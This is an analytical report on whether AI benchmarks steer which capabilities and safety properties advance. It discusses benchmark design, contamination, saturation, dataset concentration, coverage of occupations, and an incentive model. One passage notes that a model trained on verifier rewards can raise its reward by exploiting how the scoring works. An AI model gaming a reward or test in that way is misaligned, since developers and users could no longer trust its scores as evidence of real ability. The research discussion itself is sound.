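# Does the availability of benchmarks steer which AI capabilities and safety properties advance?

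## What is a benchmark, and what would it mean for one to steer progress?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. There are benchmarks for abilities such as mathematics, software repair, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. Researchers work hard to raise the scores, so the supply of benchmarks, meaning which abilities have a usable and recognised test at a given time, may influence which abilities improve and which lag. Some safety properties, such as honesty or acceptance of correction, are much harder to score than arithmetic.

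### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components of a benchmark: a problem that specifies what the model must predict, a standard dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way of comparing methods.

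SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the researchers who created an older benchmark, SWE-bench. The tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, in which a user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The model receives this report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and it must edit the files. A program then runs two groups of tests withheld from the model. One group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair; here, it checks that `kernS` returns 2*x/(x-1). The other group passes on the old code and must still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes,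 and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 33.2%.

Company publicity has partly replaced leaderboards for large language models. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and blog posts now largely define the state of the art, and that developers choose which benchmarks to highlight in them.

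### Why benchmarks worked at all

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, calls benchmarks "the rulers of AI, in both senses of the word", meaning that they measure the field and can also dominate its behaviour. Hardt gives the fullest general account of benchmarking in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He describes it as a simple competition in which the data is split in two, people can do anything they like with the training part, and their models are ranked on the test part.

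Machine learning practitioners put their test data on the internet and repeatedly checked their models against it, although under statistical theory it should have been kept hidden. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because this mostly did not lead to the expected overfitting, where top-ranked models fit the accidents of one test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over a hundred Kaggle competitions, comparing the public ranking, which entrants could consult throughout, with a final ranking on data used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images designed to differ from the image benchmark ImageNet in everything except size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. The accuracy figures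 do not carry over between datasets, and Hardt concludes that the rankings are the main scientific product of a benchmark.

He is less confident about language models. Developers train them on huge crawls of the web, so one model may have been trained on far more material resembling the test than another, in which case the ranking partly reflects that difference. On benchmarks that average many tasks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the top models.

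This is weaker evidence about steering than one might hope. Hardt writes that climbing leaderboards has been the main way machine learning advances, but grants that the success of benchmarks is more a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson. Stable rankings show that the competition picked out better methods, but not how fast the field would have moved without it.

Accounts differ on whether benchmarks helped cause a winter in AI funding or were a response to one. According to Quanta, a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the leading AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods, which helped bring on a long winter. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook that Hardt co-wrote, reports that funders had already lost faith by the mid-1980s and that the DARPA manager Charles Wayne proposed shared tests as the way out. The chapter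 quotes the linguist Kenneth Ward Church, who recalls that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

### How scores and abilities come apart

Any benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Unit tests, the automatic checks that SWE-bench uses, are a proxy for correct code. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that correct code must pass these tests but incorrect code can pass too, so under the paper's assumptions a failure is much stronger evidence that code is wrong than a pass is that it is right. Real tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, and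 many of these flaws were tests that rejected working solutions, for instance because a function had the wrong name.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the idea as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, which someone has to defend. For example, a high SWE-bench Verified score supports the claim that a model can make simple edits to existing code, but the claim that it can do a software engineer's job needs much more support. The research group Epoch AI notes that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour, and that the selection favours clearly written problems with unambiguous solutions.

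A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a statistical definition, which requires that the top models be indistinguishable and that scores have reached a ceiling. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, became saturated long ago, and current methods identify about 99.87% of the digits correctly. Once a benchmark is saturated, flat scores don't show whether the ability it tests is still improving.

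Contamination means that test material has leaked into a model's training data. OpenAI found that, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests checked for a parameter that the task description did not require, and the model's written reasoning used details recalled from the software's later release notes.

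Training can use the same kinds of tasks and automatic scoring as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones. The reward is verifiable when a program computes it by checking the result, for example by running unit tests or a proof checker. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) explains that this is attractive because a trainer who can check the answer does not have to demonstrate how to reach it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual objective, which amounts to maximising E[verify(y, y*)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). Here y is the model's answer, y* is the reference answer, and the second term penalises the model π for drifting too far from a reference model π_ref, with β setting the penalty's strength. The method suits mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and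 games. A set of tasks with this kind of automatic scoring is called a training environment when developers use it for training.

### The steering effect

Suppose an ability improves by an amount G in the two years after someone publishes a benchmark for it. Let G₀ be the amount it would have improved over the same two years without the benchmark, with all else equal. The benchmark's steering effect is G − G₀. This can be zero, and it can be negative if researchers leave the ability for a related one that is better measured. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argued that the choice of tasks can also affect methods, by overemphasising some types of model and holding back others.

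Nobody can observe G₀, and it must be defined carefully. If SWE-bench had never appeared, another group might have built a similar benchmark within months. SWE-bench itself would then have had little effect, even if coding benchmarks as a class mattered a great deal. Because this report is about the availability of benchmarks, the relevant comparison is with a world that has no usable benchmark for the ability at all.

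The essay *General capability* objects that benchmark data may be only ordinal, meaning that they can rank models but not measure how far apart they are. If so, the claim that coding improved faster than honesty has no definite meaning without a common scale. Comparisons of the same ability under different conditions also have this problem, but to a lesser degree.

Three claims tend to travel together under the heading of steering:

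- **The attention claim.** The existence of a benchmark changes what researchers and companies spend their time, money and computing power on.
- **The capability claim.** Benchmarks change what models can do, so that a model's capability profile, its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across many kinds of task, differs from what it would otherwise have been.
- **The neglect claim.** Safety properties for which no agreed, cheap and valid score exists advance more slowly because they lack one. A safety property is any feature of a model's behaviour or values that bears on harm.

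Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the others. Attention can shift with little practical result. Raji and colleagues repeat computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many researchers sought the best classifier of irises or mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. The capability claim could hold while the neglect claim fails, if work on scored abilities also improved the unscored safety properties. The neglect claim also requires that the lack of a benchmark cause a property to lag. A property may instead lag because nobody can say precisely what it is, or because no customer will pay for it, and in those cases a new benchmark might change very little.

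### What a rising score can mean

The usual evidence that benchmarks steer which AI capabilities advance is a graph in which scores start low when a benchmark appears and are high a year or two later. The rise has at least three other possible explanations in which the benchmark played little part.

One is anticipation, meaning that people build benchmarks for abilities that are about to arrive. A test on which every model scores zero cannot rank them, so builders have reason to aim just beyond what models can currently do. Coding agents already scored 20% on the original SWE-bench, and 43% on an easier subset, eight days before OpenAI released the Verified version. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explicitly describes placing bets on which capabilities will soon have economic impact and benchmarking those. Some capabilities that people benchmark are slow to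 arrive. In Epoch's EBR-bench, models play a long board game repeatedly to test whether they learn from experience, and as of August 2026 they had shown little sign of it. A review of the evidence should include cases like this, or it will cover only benchmarks whose scores rose.

A benchmark and progress on the ability it measures may also share a common cause. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes the old recipe for a reasoning benchmark as short, text-only tasks that are easy to grade and on which human experts still beat the models. Ease of grading makes a benchmark easier to build, but it also makes a verifiable reward easier to compute, so the ability might have improved just as fast with no public benchmark. Abundant data can also be a common cause, since the public code archives that supplied the SWE-bench tasks also supply training data. So can commercial demand, since companies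 will pay for software that repairs bugs whether or not anyone ranks it.

The last is inflation, in which the score rises more than the ability does. Contamination is only one cause. GPT-4o went from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on the Verified version with no change to the model, because OpenAI had removed defective tasks. More recently, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so at least roughly a tenth of the benchmark must be broken tasks that the leading model passed anyway, through lax tests, lucky guesses or prior exposure. The real gain could still be large, but the scores alone are not enough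 to measure it.

Training rewards raise the same difficulty. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned rewards from the verifier of Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. Its average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.539 at the final checkpoint, when its reward on training tasks had reached 0.752. The paper does not treat the higher reward as proof of better verification ability, since a model can also collect reward by exploiting how the scoring works.

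Suppose, as a simplification, that everything can be measured on one scale. The rise in a benchmark score is then G₀ + (G − G₀) + I, where G is the real gain, G₀ is the gain that would have happened without the benchmark, and I is the inflation. The steering effect is G − G₀. Anticipation and common causes make G₀ large, and a graph of scores shows only the total rise.

### Evidence that could separate the readings

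Held-out tasks, which developers have not been able to see or tune for, help us assess I. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ended in 2009, kept about three million ratings secret, using half for the running leaderboard and half to decide the winner. For a language model, the tasks must also be new or private, since anything on the web may be in the training data. If scores on held-out tasks rise along with the public ones, the ability is probably real, though this does not tell us what caused it.

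Estimating G₀ requires a comparison ability that resembles the benchmarked one in data, demand and ease of checking, but that no benchmark targets. If the benchmark steered progress, the benchmarked ability should have sped up more after the launch than the comparison ability did. For SWE-bench Verified, which contains only Python projects, the comparison could be bug repair in another language. But gains in one language may spill over to others. Epoch reports that on its MirrorCode benchmark, where models write whole software packages, they do nearly as well in languages with little available code as in languages with plenty. If effort aimed at Python also improves bug repair in the other language, the comparison will make the steering effect look smaller than it is.

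Abilities with no benchmark would be the most direct evidence, but measuring an ability requires a test. Researchers can write the test afterwards and run it on both old and new models, or they can keep the test secret. Epoch has a set of puzzles from an undisclosed game. Models have improved at them, although it seems unlikely that any developer trained for that game. So at least one ability has improved without a public benchmark, but it is unclear how typical that is. Epoch finds that scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, and offers two explanations. Developers may work on each domain separately and make sure that every release improves in many of them, in which case untested abilities should tend to fall behind. Or a general factor, a single underlying score, may account for most of the differences between models, in which case untested abilities should rise with the rest.

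## How concentrated is research on a few benchmarks, and what do they leave out?

The attention claim is the easiest of the three to check, because researchers publish which datasets they test on. A few groups have counted how often each dataset appears.

### Counting which datasets researchers use

Koch, Denton and colleagues made the earliest field-wide count of dataset use in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). They used Papers With Code, a website filled in largely by volunteers that linked machine learning papers to the datasets they used. In June 2021 they downloaded its records of 4,384 datasets, which they matched to 60,647 papers. They grouped papers from 2015 to 2020 by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis, and called the people working on one task a task community. Their main analysis follows 133 of the larger communities.

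For each community they calculated a Gini coefficient, the figure economists use for income inequality. Datasets take the place of people, and the number of times papers use a dataset takes the place of income. A score of 0 means that every dataset gets equal use, and a score of 1 means that a single dataset gets all of it. The formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where n is the number of datasets, xᵢ is the number of uses of dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses. The result is then multiplied by n/(n−1), since the plain formula comes out too low when there are few datasets.

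Suppose a community's papers use four datasets 26, 8, 4 and 2 times. The differences within the six pairs of counts add up to 76. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 152, and the denominator is 2 × 16 × 10 = 320. So G is 0.475, and the correction for small numbers raises it to 0.63.

That is close to the median of 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found across communities in 2020. Concentration was already high, and after controlling for the size and age of each community, they estimated that the coefficient rose moderately, by 0.113, between 2015 and 2020. In the example, a rise of about that size would take the four datasets from 22, 10, 5 and 3 uses to 26, 8, 4 and 2.

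The trend holds in most of the checks in the paper's appendix. It appears with a different measure of evenness and across all 269 broad tasks on the site, except in the smallest communities. The site's coverage is a more serious worry, because the site held only 38.9% of the 2015 papers from ten leading conferences but 68.8% of the 2020 papers. Most of the missing papers had few citations. If such papers tend to use obscure datasets, better coverage should have lowered the measured concentration over time, so the change in coverage probably doesn't explain the rise. The study also leaves out datasets that only their creators used, and including them would raise the measured concentration.

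Some concentration is unavoidable, since a field in which every paper used its own dataset would score near 0 but have no shared benchmarks. Koch and colleagues add that a community has to focus on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good, and that only a few institutions can gather some kinds of data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. A coefficient of 0.60 is therefore not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong. The coefficient also measures concentration within a task, not movement between tasks, so it can't show whether benchmarks steer research from one ability to another.

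### Borrowed datasets

In the median community, 57.8% of dataset use involved datasets built for a different task. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 74.1% in methodological fields such as transfer learning, which studies how to reuse what a model has learned on one problem for another. Researchers mostly tested on well-known datasets from elsewhere, even though they had built new ones for their own tasks. In the median community, 62.5% of the distinct datasets in use were made for that community's own task.

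Image generation is the extreme case. Only 7.49% of its papers used a dataset made for image generation, and only one of its popular datasets, a collection of face photographs called FFHQ, was designed for it. This counts against a strong version of the attention claim, since image generation became a busy field with hardly any benchmark of its own. But researchers still needed datasets, and the ones they found probably influenced which kinds of picture they learned to generate first. So a missing benchmark may do more to distort work on an ability than to prevent it. The data cannot settle this, partly because it mixes datasets that researchers adapted for the new task with those they used unchanged.

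The popular datasets also come from few institutions. Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author, and found that twelve institutions accounted for over half of 43,140 recorded uses. Under a looser definition of use, nine institutions accounted for over half, led by Princeton, Stanford and Microsoft. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight leading face recognition datasets. Koch and colleagues suggest that a few institutions may influence the whole field's research agenda through their datasets, but leave it to others to provide evidence.

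Natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that works with text, was an exception. Its median community borrowed datasets only 27.4% of the time, 76.0% of its datasets were its own, and its concentration grew more slowly. The slower growth is less certain than the lower rate of borrowing. It loses statistical significance when all 269 tasks are included, and whether concentration in NLP rose or fell depends on details of the statistical model. The lower rate of borrowing remains in the larger sample. Koch and colleagues suggest that NLP communities may be more self-sufficient because they are larger, or that text datasets may be easier to make. If the second explanation is right, the supply of benchmarks depends partly on how easy they are to make.

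The data stops in 2020, so we can't tell from it whether this exception extends to today's language models, which grew out of NLP. At that time, a research group typically worked on one task with a model made for it, whereas a company now tests a single model on dozens of benchmarks. The term "task community" therefore no longer describes the people doing the work very well.

### Benchmarks that nobody takes up

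A benchmark can only attract effort if people notice it, and many go unnoticed. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used the same website to study 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and NLP. Only 51% had results from three or more different dates. The share among all benchmarks is probably lower, because the study counted only those with at least one reported result.

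Dataset popularity was just as uneven. Among NLP datasets whose first results date from 2018, the top 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Among datasets from all years, the top 10% in NLP and the top 5% in vision each appeared in as many papers as the rest of the datasets in their field.

Publishing a benchmark is not enough to change what people work on, since about half of these benchmarks attracted almost nobody. Arguing from famous cases such as ImageNet can therefore mislead, because people remember ImageNet for how much work it drew.

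Scores on other benchmarks level off quickly. Ott and colleagues took every benchmark with at least five successive records over at least a year, and sorted the resulting 1,079 progress curves by shape. Of these, 460 rose steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump.

The 378 flattened curves may have flattened because the best models reached the ceiling, because methods stopped improving, or because researchers lost interest. The curves look the same in each case, so a flat curve alone doesn't show that a benchmark is saturated. On the 241 benchmarks with late jumps, scores barely moved for some time even though a target was available, which suggests that progress depended on something else, such as a better method.

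Researchers also seem to create benchmarks for abilities that models are already gaining, which is the anticipation effect described in the previous section. New NLP benchmarks in 2020 were concentrated in inference and reasoning, and Ott and colleagues think this is probably because models were getting better at these.

More recent work suggests that some benchmarks look exhausted before they are. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published results from eight benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. Most of these benchmarks reduce each attempt to a pass or a fail. On ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests, the top ten agents have different contest scores but tie when they are judged only on whether they beat the median human, even though nearly half of the runs do.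 In a rerun of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the pass-or-fail scoring left out. Developers who abandon a benchmark because the leaders are tied may therefore be abandoning an ability that still has plenty of room to improve.

### Have benchmarks narrowed the methods?

Concentration could affect researchers' methods as well as their topics. Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarking pushed AI towards a scientific monoculture. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with AI evaluation, summarises their argument. Several families of methods, including boosting, Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame the narrowness of benchmarks, which reward accuracy above all. Unlike the older methods, deep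 learning can reliably be made more accurate with larger models and more data. If a prestigious publication requires a record score, the safest choice for a researcher is to extend a method that already works.

The incentive they describe is plausible, but the decline of the older methods is weak evidence for it. Researchers may have dropped support vector machines because deep learning was better at the problems they cared about, in which case the benchmarks accurately reflected its advantage.

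In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) used a statistical method called topic modelling to sort AI papers on the preprint server arXiv by subject. They concluded that the diversity of topics had stagnated in recent years. Papers with authors from private companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and were more influential. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, the ethical and social implications of AI, and applications in areas such as health.

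However, the causes that Klinger and colleagues discuss are mostly economic. Companies prefer technologies that they can sell soon and use in many markets. A popular design attracts more tools and skilled people, which makes it more popular still. Luck also plays a part, since graphics chips developed for video games turned out to suit neural networks. All of this could have happened without leaderboards. Comparing subfields with strong benchmarks to subfields with weak ones, over the same years, would help to separate the effect of benchmarks from these other causes.

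### What agent benchmarks test

The studies so far concern how people spread their work over existing benchmarks. Another approach is to list what people might want AI to do and check how much of it has a test. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) did this for 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*

They classified benchmark tasks using O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. From it they built two lists, one of 23 job families, such as legal or sales, and one of 41 "skills", which are activities such as getting information. To save money, they classified only a sample of 10,288 tasks. For each benchmark, they drew tasks in batches of five until new batches added hardly any new kinds of work. They gave the text of each sampled task to GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI,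 and asked it to pick every matching entry from the lists. Most tasks matched more than one job family, which is presumably why the results by job family refer to 19,179 examples.

The examples are concentrated in computer and mathematical work, mainly programming. Computer and mathematical work accounts for 7.6% of US employment by the paper's count. Management has 1.4% of the examples and legal work has 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so an agent could in principle attempt it. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI about the study, counts 8,622 examples in computer and mathematical work and 3,186 in office and administrative support, which employs more than three times as many people. Its count for management is well above the paper's, so these numbers are rough.

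The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. A large share of the examples involve getting information or working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by the activity's importance to it. Very few examples involve interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs.

On a sample of 90 tasks, two human annotators and the language model that did the sorting agreed about 91% of the time on job families and 89% on skills. In a larger check with three annotators, described in the paper's appendix, the figures were 92% and 93%. Many of the disagreements came from vague tasks, such as "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or to computing.

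An error rate near 10% doesn't change the main finding, because computing is so far ahead of every other category. It matters much more for the small categories. If one in a hundred examples were legal tasks that the model had put in another category, the true legal share would be more than four times the reported 0.3%. That figure is therefore best read as a rough indication that there are very few legal tasks.

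The sampling also affects what the percentages mean. WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, has 16,833 tasks and SWE-bench has 2,294, but each contributed 300 to the sample, regardless of how often developers use it. The study therefore measures what the available benchmarks cover. Developers' attention could be more or less skewed than that, depending on which of the 43 benchmarks they try to do well on.

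The study by Wang and colleagues also covers only agent benchmarks. They note that many of the neglected fields already have good tests of single steps, such as classifying a text or producing a short answer, but lack tests of whole jobs. O*NET also has gaps. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, describes a Stanford project in which interviews with 132 workers in six occupations revealed 79 tasks with no counterpart in the database. Any map based on O*NET will miss such tasks, whether or not benchmarks exist for them.

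### A second map

*A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that sells evaluation and training services to AI developers, later applied a similar method to 29 benchmarks. It counts an O*NET task as covered if a language model matches it to at least five benchmark prompts. By that standard, 924 of 18,797 tasks (about 5%) are covered, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

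Mercor has a clear interest in this conclusion because it could sell benchmarks for the work that lacks them. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion to expand its evaluation and training business. The index also includes Mercor's own benchmarks, called APEX. The company does warn that any incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look too low, and it calls its results provisional. The 90% figure also depends on a language model's estimates of how long people spend on each task, and it includes a lot of physical work that no software agent could do.

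The two maps seem to disagree about some job families:

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of examples in the 43 benchmarks | Occupations covered in Mercor's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |

Legal work looks almost untested in one map and well covered in the other, mostly because the two use different definitions. Mercor counts an occupation as covered once one of its tasks has five prompts, so a few legal prompts can cover most legal occupations while remaining a tiny share of all prompts. Mercor says that the benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely touch those of legal secretaries and court clerks. It also limited the number of benchmarks per job family because software engineering and research would otherwise have dominated the list. That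 limit hides the skew that Wang and colleagues measured, but Mercor's reason for it is further evidence that the skew exists.

They also give different reasons for the pattern. Wang and colleagues believe that convenience explains it better than economic value, because benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to specify and check. Mercor finds that tasks are more likely to be covered if they belong to occupations with larger total wage bills, and infers that the AI community is starting with the largest labour markets. That would fit the view that commercial demand sets priorities. But Mercor chose its 29 benchmarks partly for their economic relevance, which would tend to favour valuable work whatever the AI community is doing, so its wage result is weak evidence about motives.

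The supply of benchmarks is also changing quickly. GDPval, which OpenAI released in the autumn of 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine sectors and had the broadest coverage among the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists newer tests of professional work, including 1,749 legal tasks that the legal AI company Harvey released in May 2026, two months after Wang's study. By comparison, 0.3% of the examples in that study is fewer than 60. A gap found one year may be filled by the next, especially where a company has a product to sell.

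### Abilities without tests

Occupations are only one way to divide up what a model might do. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead began with psychology. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide human cognition into ten faculties, in order to judge how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to require the full range of human cognitive abilities. They find useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world. They see large gaps in four areas:

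- metacognition, which is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking
- attention
- learning
- social cognition, which is the ability to interpret social situations and respond well to them

This is expert judgement, not a count, so it carries less weight as a measurement than the two maps. It does agree with them on one point. Wang and colleagues found few tasks that involve interacting with other people, and Burnell and colleagues identified a gap in social cognition using a completely different approach. Tests that need another person, or a convincing imitation of one, seem to be scarce under either approach.

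Epoch AI's board-game benchmark now tests learning, so that gap has narrowed. Burnell and colleagues are working with academics on private tests for the remaining gaps. Their ten faculties exclude a model's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks or how well its values match human ones. They call for better tools to evaluate propensities but do not attempt a full account of them.

### Could the skew be efficient?

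One argument for concentrating on software is that a model that can program can write its own tools for accounting, laboratory analysis or office work, so progress in programming helps everywhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that software skill could speed up other kinds of work. The DeepLearning.AI article goes further, calling software engineering an incubator for agents in other fields, and expresses confidence that broader benchmarks will eventually come.

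The reply can hold even if the benefits elsewhere are small. Suppose a unit of effort on programming helps each of the other 22 job families a tenth as much as a unit of direct effort would. If every family is equally valuable and direct effort helps only its own family, the programming effort produces 2.2 times as much total benefit outside computing as direct effort on any one of those families, in addition to improving programming itself.

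But programming skill is unlikely to help equally with all kinds of work. It should help a great deal with analysing a spreadsheet and less with deciding whether to close a branch office. Wang and colleagues say that management and legal work often have ambiguous objectives and results that are hard to verify until much later, and that general software benchmarks miss much of what is specific to other fields. Adding more software benchmarks also has diminishing returns. Eight of their 43 benchmarks are already for software engineering, and the broad usefulness of programming doesn't by itself justify building a ninth before the first good one for management. An employer who wants to know whether a model can already do a particular job also still needs a test of that job.

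The reply also affects what we can conclude from these counts. If programming skill transfers well to other work, models could become good at management without any management benchmark, and the skewed supply of benchmarks would have little effect on their capabilities. If it transfers poorly, their capabilities should come to be skewed in the same way as the supply. The numbers of papers, datasets and benchmark tasks would be the same in both cases, so they show that supply is skewed and, for the years up to 2020, that attention was too, but not that this affects what models can do.

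Wang and colleagues also measured performance, as the number of steps a task can have before agents stop completing it reliably. Software engineering was among the fields where agents did best, which is consistent with the capability claim. But their success there fell sharply as tasks grew longer, and they could handle longer tasks in design. Even if performance matched benchmark supply perfectly, the common causes discussed earlier, plentiful data and easy checking, could explain the match.

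## Why would effort move toward what is measured, and when would it not?

If benchmarks distort what models can do, they presumably do so through the choices of developers, who have limited staff and computing power and get more credit for some results than for others. In economic models of this kind of choice, which long predate language models, rewarding one task can either reduce or increase effort on another.

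### A teacher with two tasks

The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), whose main example is a proposal to pay schoolteachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics replied that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to drill whatever was on the test, and that a fixed wage would be better than pay based only on what schools can measure.

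In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The school benefits from both but observes only a noisy test score, x = t₁ + ε. It pays a wage of αx + β, where β is fixed and α is the bonus per point. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so teachers do some of both kinds of work even without a bonus.

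A larger bonus raises t₁. Its effect on t₂ depends on C₁₂, which is how much an extra unit of effort on basic skills adds to the marginal cost of effort on higher-order thinking. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. A teacher who has spent the evening writing drills finds it harder to prepare a debate as well, so t₂ falls. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and t₂ rises. The best bonus for the school is

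α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

Here B₁ and B₂ are the school's benefits from slightly more of each kind of effort, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's own marginal cost rises, r is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the test. The numerator is the gain from better basic teaching minus the value of the higher-order teaching it displaces. If the loss exceeds the gain, the school should pay no bonus, even if the test is perfectly accurate (σ² = 0), because accuracy changes only the denominator.

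The conflict is sharpest when workers care how much total effort they put in but not how they divide it between tasks. Any bonus then draws all their effort to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this case to a homeowner who could pay a builder extra for finishing on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that a fixed price is best if the unmeasured work is essential.

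Their real-world evidence is indirect. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no bonus for sales or profit. On the multitask view, a franchisee owns the outlet's long-term value and so won't neglect it to chase sales, whereas a manager on commission might. This difference in pay fits the model, but it might have other explanations.

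### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration and do not describe any real company. A developer puts effort e₁ into an ability that may get a benchmark and e₂ into one that has none. The efforts earn b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ and cost (e₁² + e₂² + 2k·e₁·e₂)/2, where k plays the part of C₁₂. The unmeasured ability still earns something, because users notice it and staff care about it. The developer increases each effort until its marginal cost equals its reward, so b₁ = e₁ + k·e₂ and b₂ = e₂ + k·e₁. Solving these gives

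e₁ = (b₁ − k·b₂)/(1 − k²) and e₂ = (b₂ − k·b₁)/(1 − k²)

Let b₂ stay at 0.6, and suppose that the arrival of a benchmark raises b₁ from 0.6 to 1.0.

| Relation between the tasks | k | Measured effort e₁ | Unmeasured effort e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | 0.40 → 0.93 | 0.40 → 0.13 |
| They are independent | 0 | 0.60 → 1.00 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| They help each other | −0.5 | 1.20 → 1.73 | 1.20 → 1.47 |

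The answer depends on the sign of k. The benchmark and the reward are the same in every row, and measured effort rises in every row, so we cannot use a rising benchmark score to determine which row applies.

When the tasks compete, effort on the unmeasured task (e₂) falls to zero once the reward for the measured task (b₁) reaches 1.2. But e₂ also depends on the reward for the unmeasured task (b₂), which could rise if, for instance, customers started to pay more for that ability. With b₁ at 1.0, raising b₂ from 0.6 to 0.8 would bring e₂ back to 0.40.

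Falling costs can hide the diversion, because an unmeasured ability can get more effort every year and still get much less than it would have without the benchmark. Suppose that k is 0.5 and that all costs fall to a quarter of their old level while the benchmark arrives. Each effort level is then four times its value in the table, so e₂ rises from 0.40 to 0.53. Without the benchmark, it would have risen to 1.60.

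### Which inputs compete

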